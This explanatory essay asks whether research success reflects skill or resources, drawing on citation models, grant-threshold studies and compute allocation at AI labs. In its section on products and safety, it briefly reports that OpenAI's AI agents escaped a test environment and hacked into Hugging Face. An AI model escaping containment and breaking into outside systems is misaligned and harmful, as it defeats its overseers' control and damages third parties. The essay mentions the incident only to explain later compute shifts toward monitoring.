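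Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, made the same objection to the *Q* model. Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced misprints that spread from one reference list to another, and estimated that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. Simkin therefore simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations go to papers at random. In each later six-month step, scientists mostly copy earlier citations, and are more likely to copy one if the cited author already has many citations in total. A tenth of citations are self-citations.

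After 20 steps, or ten years, some scientists had far more than their share of successful papers. In a typical run, one scientist had three of the 25 most cited papers, and another had two. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more, whereas the probability under pure chance is about 0.2%. The simulated citations also resembled the patterns that had led Sinatra and colleagues to introduce *Q*. Simkin adds that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves for the pure lottery. The corrected curve still fits worse than the *Q* model, but by much less.

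The simulation shows that the pattern can arise without differences in ability, but this doesn't rule out such differences among real researchers. Everyone in the simulation publishes the same number of papers, all at the start, so it can't explain why some people write more or test the random-impact rule. Real careers also provide some evidence against a simple reputation effect. If a famous paper drew attention to everything its author did next, the papers after it should get more citations than the ones before, but Sinatra and colleagues found no detectable difference.

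Simkin also accepts that citations carry some information about merit. In *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021), Simkin split *Q* into two further factors:

*Q* = *T* × *R*

*T* is the achievement that a prize committee recognizes, and *R* is everything unrelated to it, such as a talent for promoting one's work. Of the 25 Nobel laureates among the physicists, only five were in the top 25 by *Q*. From the laureates' positions in the ranking, Simkin estimated a correlation of 0.65 between log *Q* and log *T*. Squaring this correlation shows that recognized achievement accounts for 42% of the variance in log *Q*, and everything else for 58%. If *Q* accounts for 18% of the variance in a single paper's impact, recognized achievement accounts for about 8% of that variance.

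That estimate is based on 25 people and on the assumption that Nobel committees judge achievement correctly. It also doesn't separate skill from resources, because a scientist may need an expensive instrument to make a prizewinning discovery.

### What else Q may contain

Sinatra and colleagues write that it is unknown how education, institution and other outside influences affect *Q*, and that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected them. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites this as a reason not to read *Q* as ability. Albert-László Barabási, the *Q* study's senior author, told an interviewer, "I don't understand where this quality factor comes from."

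The main argument for treating *Q* as personal is that it is stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 long careers, and in 95.1% of cases the two values differed by no more than chance would explain. Leaving out individual collaborators also made little difference to *Q*. But resources can be just as stable. As Davis notes, a researcher who starts at a top institution has good students, equipment and funding from the beginning, so one would expect a steady *Q*. The sample also excludes everyone who quit within 20 years, including any able people who never got the resources to continue.

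Suppose two physicists are equally skilled, but one has four times the resources for every paper. If impact grows with the square root of resources, that physicist's *Q* is twice as high. Given the spread in *Q* that Sinatra and colleagues measured, doubling an average physicist's *Q* would lift them above about 93% of the sample. The better-funded physicist would look exceptional despite getting half as much impact per unit of resources as the other.

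This is possible because *Q* measures impact per paper, whereas yield is results per GPU-hour. A scientist with a high *Q* can have a high or low yield, depending on how many GPU-hours each paper took. Janosov and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether *Q* reflects access to resources, which would require data on the resources each scientist had.

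## What happens when resources change and the scientist does not

Publication records alone cannot separate skill from resources, but the rules for awarding grants sometimes make it possible to do so. When a panel ranks applicants and funds only those at the top, the last person funded and the first person rejected have nearly equally strong applications, but only one gets the money. Prizes and moves between universities allow similar comparisons.

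### Just above and just below the line

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed young scientists in the Netherlands. Between 2000 and the time of the study, the Dutch research council had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 applicants through a program that starts with a €250,000 grant for recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the applicants, and everyone above a threshold wins. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners of each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that ability declines only gradually down the ranking, so if later careers differ sharply at the threshold, the grant must be the reason.

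| Outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

The near-winners were 2.6 times as likely as the near-losers to win a mid-career grant later, partly because they applied about 1.5 times as often and partly because those who applied were about 1.8 times as likely to succeed. Most of the near-losers had stayed in science and in the country, but many stopped competing. Applicants with neighboring ranks elsewhere on the list had similar chances of a mid-career grant, so a hidden difference in ability is an unlikely explanation.

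Eight years after the first competition, the near-winners had received about €180,000 more than the near-losers from four major grant programs, not counting the original €250,000. The gap between the best and worst applicants on the whole list was about €450,000, so 40% of that gap could come from landing just above the threshold rather than just below it.

The extra money had no visible effect on research. Higher-ranked applicants published more and were cited more than lower-ranked ones, but this was already true before the competition, and no jump appeared at the threshold afterward. In the accounting identity, applicants who narrowly won had more resources than those who narrowly lost and about the same output, so their yield was lower.

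The marginal return on a grant may still be positive. The comparison covers only people near the threshold, its margins of error leave room for a modest benefit, and some near-losers may have had money from sources outside the study. The result is stronger evidence against using past funding as a sign of ability, because two people with the same publication record can end up with very different grant records.

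*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found much the same in the United Kingdom, where winning an early-career medical research grant led to more research income later but no other overall difference in academic output. Among women, however, those who won an award increased their citations and their influence in their field more than those who did not. Averages like this can therefore hide groups for whom resources matter a great deal.

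Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) also used the funding cutoff, in a study of applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. They estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million added only one publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. Many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, however, so a study of this kind measures the effect of winning a particular grant, which can be much smaller than the effect of having the money. If two-thirds of the rejected applicants had replaced the whole amount, the average difference in resources would have been under $600,000, and each extra paper would have cost a third of what it seems to.

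Losing a grant competition can also change who stays in the comparison. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared junior scientists who narrowly won or missed NIH grants. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but the ones who remained went on to outperform the narrow winners. One possible reason is that failure drives out less determined people, which raises the average of those left, though the study found that departures alone did not seem to explain the whole advantage. People may also learn from failure or work harder after it. In either case, an early loss of resources is a poor guide to what a researcher can do later.

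### Money, freedom and reputation at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

Becoming an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, changes a scientist's circumstances more than winning a single grant near a cutoff. HHMI appoints leading biomedical scientists for five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and gives them large budgets while they stay at their own universities.

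In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants, which then had shorter review cycles and paid for more narrowly defined projects. Judging by the comparison, the HHMI investigators published roughly 40% more papers than they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many of the most highly cited ones.

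People often cite this as evidence for funding people instead of projects. The blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that a program built around a narrow elite could expand much. The gain is also hard to attribute to freedom, because HHMI gives its investigators more money as well. If an appointment doubled a scientist's budget, 40% more papers would mean 30% fewer papers per dollar, while the number of highly cited papers per dollar would hardly change. HHMI also chooses scientists it expects to do well, and a comparison based on past achievements cannot fully correct for this if the selection panel is good at predicting future ones.

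An HHMI appointment also makes a scientist more prominent. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) isolates that effect by examining citations to papers that investigators published before their appointment. An appointment cannot improve a paper already in print, so if its citations rise afterward, the likely reason is that other scientists now see its author differently.

Azoulay and colleagues compared the HHMI papers with papers by 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. For each HHMI paper, they looked for a match from the same journal and year, with about the same number of authors, the scientist in the same position in the author list, and nearly the same citation history up to the appointment. They found a match for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

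Across all the pairs, the appointment made little difference to citations. When Azoulay and colleagues plotted the papers by age, those published two or more years before the appointment showed no visible gain. Papers from the year just before it received about 24 more citations over ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68. The gain was larger for younger or less well-known investigators, and for papers in less prestigious journals or on newer subjects, where readers have less information to judge a paper by.

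Even this gain may not be purely a matter of reputation. Papers published a few months before the appointment had little time to collect citations, so the matching is weakest for them. The HHMI panel may have recognized some of them as important before they were widely cited. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra citations did not come mainly from the scientific elite who sit on such panels, but other scientists could have reached the panel's judgment independently.

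The study also shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of reputation. When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers written after the appointment, matching scientists mainly on their earlier successes, papers by HHMI investigators received about 12% more citations. Requiring the matched papers to be in the same journal removed more than a third of that gap. Some of the apparent reward for fame therefore came from differences in the papers themselves, which better students and equipment could have produced. Reputation brings some extra credit, but the effect is too small and short-lived to explain why a few scientists get so much more recognition than others.

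### Larger groups at prestigious universities

Universities differ in the people and money they provide. In 2019 Samuel Way and colleagues examined 2,453 early-career computer scientists at 205 departments in the United States and Canada. They matched people with similar training at departments of different prestige, and people with different training at departments of similar prestige. Productivity depended on where people worked, not where they had trained. The study did not establish what prestigious departments provided that made researchers more productive.

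Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, argue that professors at elite universities publish more mostly because of labor. They combined employment records, 1.6 million publications and a federal survey of graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD). The data cover 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines at 262 American universities from 2008 to 2017. Professors at the most prestigious universities published about twice as many papers a year as those at the least prestigious.

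Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with members of the professor's own research group and all the others. If each group paper has one junior author, then

papers per professor = papers without the group + (group members × papers per member)

A professor can therefore publish more by writing more without the group, by having more productive students, or by having more students.

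The closest parallel in science to a researcher with more GPU-hours but no higher yield from each is a professor with more students, each no more productive than students elsewhere. Group members correspond to GPU-hours, and papers per member to yield.

To see which term varies with prestige, Zhang and colleagues sorted universities within each discipline into ten levels, each with about the same number of professors. They then estimated how much each kind of output rose from one level to the next.

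| Papers per year | Increase per level | Increase from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| By professors, with group members | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| By professors, without group members | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| By each group member | 0.0075 | 0.07 |

Group members at the top level each published only slightly more than those at the bottom, but there were many more of them. In disciplines where professors normally publish with their groups, the top level had 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the bottom level. The ratio ranged from 1.4 in psychology to 8.2 in biology.

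Prestigious departments have more funded students in the other disciplines too, but professors there seldom publish with them. If prestigious departments simply hired better professors, we would expect professors with more students to publish more in these disciplines as well. Zhang and colleagues found that funded labor predicted output only in fields where professors and students publish together. Professors in those fields published 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 elsewhere, but they wrote almost the same number without their groups (0.74 and 0.78).

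Authorship order fits the explanation too. In many sciences, papers list the person who did most of the work first and the head of the group last. Professors with more funded labor around them had more papers as last author but not as first author.

The study also followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Zhang and colleagues matched those who moved to places with more funded labor to similar professors who moved to places with less. Three to four years later, those who had moved to places with more funded labor had an average of 0.9 more group members, with a margin of error of 0.4. This comparison comes closest in the study to changing the resources while keeping the scientist the same, but it measures only group size. Linking larger groups to more papers relies on the other comparisons.

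There is further reason for caution. By the figures in the table, papers with group members make up 60% of the gap between top and bottom, and papers that professors wrote without their groups make up the other 40%. Zhang and colleagues call the second part modest and do not explain it. It could reflect skill, lighter teaching or better colleagues elsewhere in the university.

The way they counted group members also makes equal productivity easier to find. They had no staff lists, so they counted junior co-authors at the same address over three years, which leaves out students who join a group and never publish. If half of a ten-person group produced nothing, the data would show a group of five with normal productivity. Similarly, counting only the GPU-hours behind successful experiments would make a wasteful AI researcher look as efficient as a careful one. Some waste at the top is plausible,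 since professors there had 4.2 times the funded labor but only about twice the output, although the labor figure covers only 12 disciplines and the output figure covers all 25.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence shows that most of elite researchers' advantage in number of papers comes with larger groups. Their conclusion that the dominance of these researchers is not due to greater skill or insight goes further than the evidence. Skill may help a professor get a job where large groups are possible, and counting papers doesn't measure their quality.

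### Where the gap in citations comes from

Differences in citations are harder to explain by group size. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* compared researchers in six scientific and technical fields over the first 15 years of their careers. Those at elite institutions had published 8.5% more papers on average than the others (21.8 compared with 20.1), but they had 62% more citations in total, with about 23 per paper instead of 15. More students would raise the number of papers, but it is less obvious why they would raise the number of citations per paper.

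The workplace seems to matter here too. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that foreign-trained professors in the United States published more papers than US-trained ones, and more papers among the 1% most cited. When the study compared professors at the same institution, in the same field, at the same rank and in the same year, the difference in highly cited papers fell from 0.09 a year to about zero, while the difference in all papers fell only from 1.13 to 0.89.

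In this case, the number of papers varied mostly between colleagues in the same department, while the number of highly cited papers varied between departments. The department may not have caused the citations, because universities choose whom to hire and colleagues in one department have met the same hiring standard. Separating the department's effect from the effect of hiring would require studying scientists who moved for reasons unrelated to their work.

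### Diminishing returns to larger labs

If large labs produce more mainly because they are large, a funder needs to know how much the next dollar or student adds. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied 398 heads of life-science groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more, but a group twice as large published less than twice as much, and group size was only very weakly related to citations. Cook and colleagues calculated that funding more small groups would produce more than enlarging existing ones, unless a student or postdoc costs less than a fifth as much as a group leader.

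If output grows with the square root of group size, two groups of five produce 41% more than one group of ten. But that assumes the second group has a leader as good as the first, which is what people dispute when they argue about star researchers.

US grant data show a similar pattern. Jeremy Berg, then director of the NIH institute for general medical sciences, compared the funding of its investigators in 2006 with the papers they published over the next few years. The correlation was only 0.14, so differences in funding accounted for about 2% of the differences in output. Productivity leveled off at around $700,000 a year in direct costs. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* converts this to a total of just over $1 million, including university overheads such as buildings and administration.

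Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, found no plateau among Canadian researchers, but those researchers' grants were all far below the level where Berg had seen one. Better-funded researchers scored higher on every measure of impact. Even so, funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation in impact, and Fortin and Currie concluded that productivity was not strongly related to funding.

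A weak correlation between funding and output does not imply a low return on funding, however. Suppose doubling anyone's budget always doubled their output, but luck and skill made output vary a hundredfold among people with the same budget. Funding would then explain little of the variation in output, even though each extra dollar was as productive as the last. Estimating the marginal return requires knowing how steeply output rises with funding, not just how strongly the two are correlated.

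Comparisons between people can also hide how quickly returns diminish for each of them. Suppose that every scientist's output is *q* × √*c*, where *q* is skill and *c* is funding, and that a funder gives four times as much money to scientists who are twice as skilled. The better-funded scientists produce 2 × √4 = 4 times as much. Across the group, output rises in proportion to funding, so returns do not appear to diminish. But if the funder doubled one person's grant, that person's output would rise by only 41%.

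If funders do favor more able scientists, these studies probably underestimate how sharply returns diminish. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* traced grant money through the people labs employed and found that its greatest effects were on papers that the lab's head did not coauthor. Studies that count only the head's own papers would miss these and err in the opposite direction, making large grants look less productive than they are.

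An NIH analysis of more than 70,000 investigators, led by Michael Lauer, found that citation impact rose with funding, but with diminishing returns. In May 2017, NIH proposed limiting most scientists to roughly the equivalent of three standard grants so that it could support more people. Opponents objected that the limit would penalize some of the most productive labs and discourage collaboration. NIH dropped the plan in June and set aside money for early- and mid-career scientists instead.

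The objection about productive labs is hard to settle with an average curve, because returns could diminish quickly for most scientists and slowly for a few exceptional ones. A uniform limit would then reduce output more than the average suggests. But the fact that top scientists produce more at every level of funding would not show that their returns diminish more slowly. In the formula above, someone with twice the skill produces twice as much at every budget, yet doubling their grant still raises their output by only 41%. The case for a limit depends on how much output the best scientists would lose without their last grant, compared with what someone else would produce with it.

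### Telescopes and supercomputers

Results per dollar are hard to compare with results per GPU-hour because money buys many things. Time on a shared scientific instrument is closer to GPU-hours. For example, astronomers compete for hours on the Hubble Space Telescope, and those who are awarded time all use the same telescope.

Hubble's selection process also changed in 2018, when reviewers began assessing proposals without seeing who wrote them. In the first round after the change, 8.7% of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0% of those led by men. In previous years, men had the higher success rate. One round is too little to establish the size of the effect, and success rates don't measure how much science each hour of observing produced.

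Hiding applicants' names makes it possible to test whether reviewers had given famous astronomers telescope time because they used it better. If so, papers and citations per hour should fall once the names are hidden. If reviewers had mostly been rewarding reputation, results per hour should stay the same or rise. A comparison of citations would have to allow for the authors' fame.

Academic supercomputing is an even closer comparison to AI research. From 2011 to 2022, XSEDE, a network funded by the US National Science Foundation, gave American researchers free computing time based on written proposals. Applicants for large amounts had to explain what they would compute and justify the hours they requested, so the hours depended on the problem as well as the person. A climate scientist may need a million processor-hours for one simulation, while a chemist may get dozens of results from the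 same amount. Dividing papers by hours would make the chemist look far more skilled, so a fair comparison has to be between researchers working on the same kind of problem.

### How far the parallel with AI labs goes

A researcher at an AI company who has four times the GPU-hours of a colleague is in much the same position as a professor with four times the students. The Dutch grants show that a large gap in resources can begin with a difference of a few places in a ranking and widen with later decisions. Researchers at a leading lab have all passed a demanding hiring process, so many of them may be as close in ability as the applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff.

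But a new student brings ideas and judgment as well as time, and can run one project while the professor is busy with another, whereas a GPU only runs what someone has designed. A researcher whose compute quadruples may run short of good experiments, or of time to interpret them, sooner than a professor whose group quadruples. So differences in compute might produce smaller differences in output than differences in staff do.

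Other differences suggest that compute matters more than grants. A scientist who loses one grant can apply for another, which is one reason Jacob and Lefgren found such a small effect. A researcher at an AI company usually cannot take confidential code and data elsewhere, and few could pay for the chips themselves, since renting even 10,000 GPU-hours costs about $27,000. A smaller AI experiment also does not always work, whereas a biology group can often do a smaller version of its project with one fewer student.

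Computer science is also less unequal than the sciences that dominate these studies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the most prestigious tenth of computer science had 13.2% of the field's funded students and postdocs, compared with about 10% under an even division. In biology the share was 31.6%. Academic computer scientists therefore compete with more equal staffs than biologists do, but these figures don't measure how equally they share computing power.

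AI companies could measure yield better than universities can. They can automatically record the GPU-hours behind every experiment, including the failures, and a change to a model often has a measurable effect within days. A company that ranks requests for compute and approves them until the chips run out also creates a threshold like the Dutch one. It could later give the requests just below the threshold the same number of GPU-hours as those just above it, and compare the results.

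## How AI labs divide compute among researchers

Researchers at an AI company depend on their own managers for compute, whereas academic scientists apply to outside panels for money. Most public information about how managers divide compute concerns OpenAI and comes from interviews with its executives and from staff who spoke to reporters. These accounts contain a good deal of information about who decides and how often, but almost none about how many GPU-hours individual researchers get.

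### How much there is to divide

Like OpenAI, the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their research compute on something other than final training runs, according to Denain and Wu. Both companies disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
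| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The two Chinese totals come from company filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost. They started with the number of arithmetic operations in each run and converted it to GPU-hours:

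GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600)

For example, an Nvidia H800 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% of that speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assumed that chips usually reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main stage of training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so this run could cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The shares in the table are therefore rough. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

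The last column covers more than experiments, including models that companies train but never release. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and GPUs sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. Yield partly measures engineering skill, because idle time counts toward GPU-hours. If two researchers judge ideas equally well, the one who keeps the chips busier will have a higher yield.

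Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a podcast interview that its research organization had about 500 people (Core Memory, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, 2025). If 500 people had shared the $4.5 billion equally, each would have had $9 million. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would pay for about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or 20 times what the whole SmolLM3 team used for experiments and debugging. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different years.

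### Quarterly budgets at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources and reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

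According to these sources, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected requests from the Superalignment team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

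One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company then tripled its compute, 5% of the original amount would be less than 2% of the new total.

Even so, Superalignment may have had more compute per person than other teams. It had about 25 members, so an equal division in an organization of 500 would have given it 5%. It could have received far less than 20% and still been well above average. Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but other teams whose requests OpenAI turned down could probably have said the same.

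### From 300 projects to a few large bets

By late 2025, OpenAI's research leaders were reviewing projects more often. Chen told Core Memory that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, tried to understand each one, and ranked them. They showed staff which projects mattered most both by telling them and by how they allocated compute. Some projects got no funding, and Chen said telling people so was the hardest part. He also said researchers were "very creative" about making backroom deals for GPUs.

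Chen and Pachocki ranked projects, but with 500 people and 300 projects there were fewer than two people per project on average. Training a large model takes many people, so many of the other projects must have had only one or two. For those, ranking the project came close to ranking the person. Spending half an hour on each project would have taken 150 hours, almost four working weeks, so Chen and Pachocki probably relied on summaries and other people's opinions for most of the list. A researcher's reputation could easily have influenced both, although Chen did not say that it did.

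In a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Chen described a more concentrated approach. OpenAI's research has three main parts: pre-training, in which models learn from huge amounts of data; reinforcement learning, in which they learn to reason by being rewarded for good answers; and alignment and post-training, which shape how they behave. Each has perhaps three to five large bets, or nine to 15 in total. Research leaders assign large blocks of compute to these bets and give managers flexible pools, which managers can use for projects they believe in or to adjust the leaders' allocations.

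Under this arrangement, a researcher's compute depends heavily on whether they work on one of the bets. Someone with a different idea needs a manager willing to give it part of a pool. Chen did not give the size of the pools, which determines how much a manager's opinion of a researcher can matter. If the pools hold a tenth of the compute, most differences in compute between researchers will come from which bet they work on. If they hold half, managers have much more room to favor individuals.

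### Products and safety

OpenAI's researchers also compete with its products for compute. In an interview that Business Insider reported on in October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that senior executives set the split between research and products, and research leaders divide the research share. He said a small team then moves GPUs to new projects as old ones wind down.

In 2026, OpenAI canceled its video generator, Sora. Brockman called the technology amazing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but said a shortage of compute had forced the company to concentrate on areas that support one another. Final training runs can also take a lot of compute away from experiments. Brockman said OpenAI had trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs. One day of such a run uses at least 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough for 8,000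 experiments of the size the SmolLM3 team typically ran.

If a company cancels a project for strategic reasons, the people on it lose their compute regardless of how well they were using it. Such cancellations can help separate the effects of skill and resources. A company could compare people from the same canceled project who moved to well-funded projects with those who moved to poorly funded ones, much as Zhang and colleagues compared professors who changed universities. The comparison would work only if managers had not sent the most able people to the well-funded projects.

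Safety work also takes a share of compute. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Chen told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had since moved between 5% and 10% of its compute from training to safety work, including monitoring of all training runs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This is only the increase in safety's share, and it includes monitoring as well as research, so it can't be compared directly with the 20% promised to Superalignment.

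In August, OpenAI had estimated that new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This would be consistent with the other figure if the monitoring applied to between a quarter and half of the company's compute. If the extra 20% comes out of a project's own budget, the project can run only 83% as many experiments as before. Its researchers' yield would then appear 17% lower, even though their skill had not changed. Comparisons of results per GPU-hour from before and after the change would have to correct for this.

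### Equal credits and open access

Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, gave each researcher the same compute credit, and researchers could pool their credits to run something larger. Noam Shazeer, who worked there, described this system in a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. For its Gemini models, Google later moved to a system in which leaders make most of the decisions. Shazeer said the change had encouraged people to work together and reduced the number of groups building the same thing.

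Equal credits make researchers much easier to compare. If nobody pools, everyone has the same GPU-hours, so any difference in output has to come from yield, which includes luck. Pooling makes the comparison harder, because people would presumably lend their credits to colleagues they expect to succeed. But without pooling, nobody could run a large test. If each person had 500 GPU-hours, a test that needed 3,000 would take six people's credits.

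At the Chinese company DeepSeek, researchers could decide how much compute to use, at least at first. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the outlet 36Kr in 2024 that anyone with an idea could use the company's training cluster without approval. Once an idea looked promising, the company assigned more resources to it. Liang's example was multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. It began as one young researcher's personal interest, and DeepSeek then formed a team that took several months to make it work.

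Under open access, heavy compute use doesn't show that managers think highly of a researcher. Someone who tries every idea immediately will use more GPU-hours than someone who thinks first, and may have a lower yield as a result. Once the cluster is full, open access alone can't determine who gets compute, so someone has to decide whose experiments wait, either directly or by setting a rule in the scheduling software.

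| Lab | Who decides | What receives the compute | When it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Company leaders | Teams | Every quarter, with extra requests in between |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | Chen and Pachocki | Projects | Every one to two months |
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | Research leaders and managers | Large bets, plus projects that managers choose | At allocation reviews; managers can adjust amounts |
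| Google Brain | A fixed rule | Individuals, who could pool their credits | Not given |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Researchers, then company leaders | Individuals, then promising projects | At any time |

Meta has advertised compute to potential recruits. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's new superintelligence lab would have by far the greatest compute per researcher. Compute per researcher is an average, so a company can raise it by hiring fewer people as well as by buying more chips. The average doesn't show how a lab divides its compute. It is 100,000 GPU-hours if ten researchers get 100,000 each, or if one gets 910,000 and the other nine get 10,000 each.

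### Does past success bring more compute?

None of these executives said that researchers with better track records get more GPU-hours. The most direct evidence that a person's standing matters comes from Kahn, whose sources said that only one member of Superalignment, Ilya Sutskever, had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had a long list of influential results, but he was also a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member, so their remark doesn't show which of these gave him that political capital.

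Sutskever stopped working at the company after voting in November 2023 to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five sources told Kahn that Superalignment's compute problems then got worse, while another said they had existed from the start. If the five are right, the remaining members had less compute but were as skilled as before, so comparing their work before and after could show how much resources matter. But they lost Sutskever's ideas at the same time, and nobody has published the team's GPU-hours for the two periods.

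Chen's remarks suggest another way that past success can lead to control over compute. He told Latent Space that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research in the past, and these managers control the flexible pools. They may spend the pools on other people's experiments, which would put them in a similar position to the head of a university lab, whose list of papers grows with the size of the group.

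A respected researcher's support can also help an idea get compute. Chen's example was OpenAI's early work on models that reason step by step before answering. Many colleagues saw no need for it because existing methods were working well. Chen gave Pachocki and Sutskever's conviction much of the credit for pushing ahead, and said that even then it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. A junior researcher with the same idea might well have failed to get the compute. But executives are more likely to talk about bets that succeeded, so a fair test would also have to include senior researchers' bets that failed.

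Researchers can win compute with evidence as well as reputation. Chen said that several core parts of OpenAI's research plan began with researchers whose ideas no leader was promoting, and who changed their leaders' minds with strong evidence. But producing that evidence takes compute, so a researcher whose manager won't allocate any for a first experiment has no results to show. Even a lab that judges ideas by evidence may therefore never hear about some of its best ideas.

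### How quickly managers form an opinion

Chen said that it usually becomes clear within six months to a year which new researchers will have the most impact. He was talking about recognizing talent, not dividing compute, but managers probably consider these opinions when they hand out compute from their pools.

Managers can still mistake luck for skill after six months. If 100 equally skilled people each ran 20 experiments with a 30% chance of success, about five would have ten or more successes, and three or four would have two or fewer. A manager who counted only successes would see at least a fivefold difference between these two groups.

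Real managers also see how someone chooses and interprets experiments, so their judgments should be better than a count. But Chen described part of the assessment as a gut check of whether a person's intuitions match the manager's own. If managers rely on this check when they divide compute, people who think like the current leaders will get more, whether or not their ideas are better.

Frequent reviews could make early luck matter sooner. In the earlier example, eight yearly budget decisions led to very unequal budgets. With a review every one to two months, eight decisions would take only eight to 16 months. But frequent reviews also give leaders more chances to correct a mistake, and many experiments would not produce a clear result between one review and the next.

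A researcher whose project fails can start again with a new idea and a normal budget if the lab blames only the project, but if it blames the researcher, one unlucky year can reduce their compute for a long time. Chen told Core Memory that some of OpenAI's best researchers have a huge number of ideas, many of them bad, and then come up with a phenomenal one just as others begin to doubt them. This suggests that OpenAI tolerates repeated failure from at least some people. It also means that counting successful experiments would underrate these researchers, because their few successes are worth much more than most.

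### What a lab would need to record

No AI lab appears to have published GPU-hours by researcher. To do so, a lab would have to decide how to divide the GPU-hours of shared projects. Suppose five people share a project that uses a million GPU-hours. One of them designs all the experiments, and another launches 80% of them. The system's logs might assign 800,000 GPU-hours to the person who launched the experiments, an equal division would assign 200,000 to each member, and a third method would assign the full million to the designer. The researchers' yields would differ greatly depending on the method, much as a scientist's measured productivity depends on whether papers are credited by whole, fractional or first-author counting.

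To find out whether a strong track record helps researchers get compute, a lab would also need to keep the requests it turned down. For each request, it could record who made it, how many GPU-hours they asked for and received, and how promising reviewers thought the idea was. If people with strong track records got more compute than others for equally promising ideas, their track records would be the likely reason. The reviewers would have to rate the ideas without knowing whose they were, as reviewers of Hubble telescope proposals do, because a famous name could raise the rating. That would be difficult in an organization of 500 people, where reviewers could often guess who had proposed an idea.

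## Why small skill gaps can become large gaps in compute, output and pay

A lab that wanted as many results as possible would give its best researchers a share of compute more than proportional to their skill. The gap in output between them and their colleagues would then be larger than the gap in skill.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that a researcher's output is

output = *q* × *c*^*a*

where *q* is skill, *c* is GPU-hours, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for everyone. The marginal return is the derivative of output with respect to *c*:

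marginal return = *a* × *q* × *c*^(*a* − 1)

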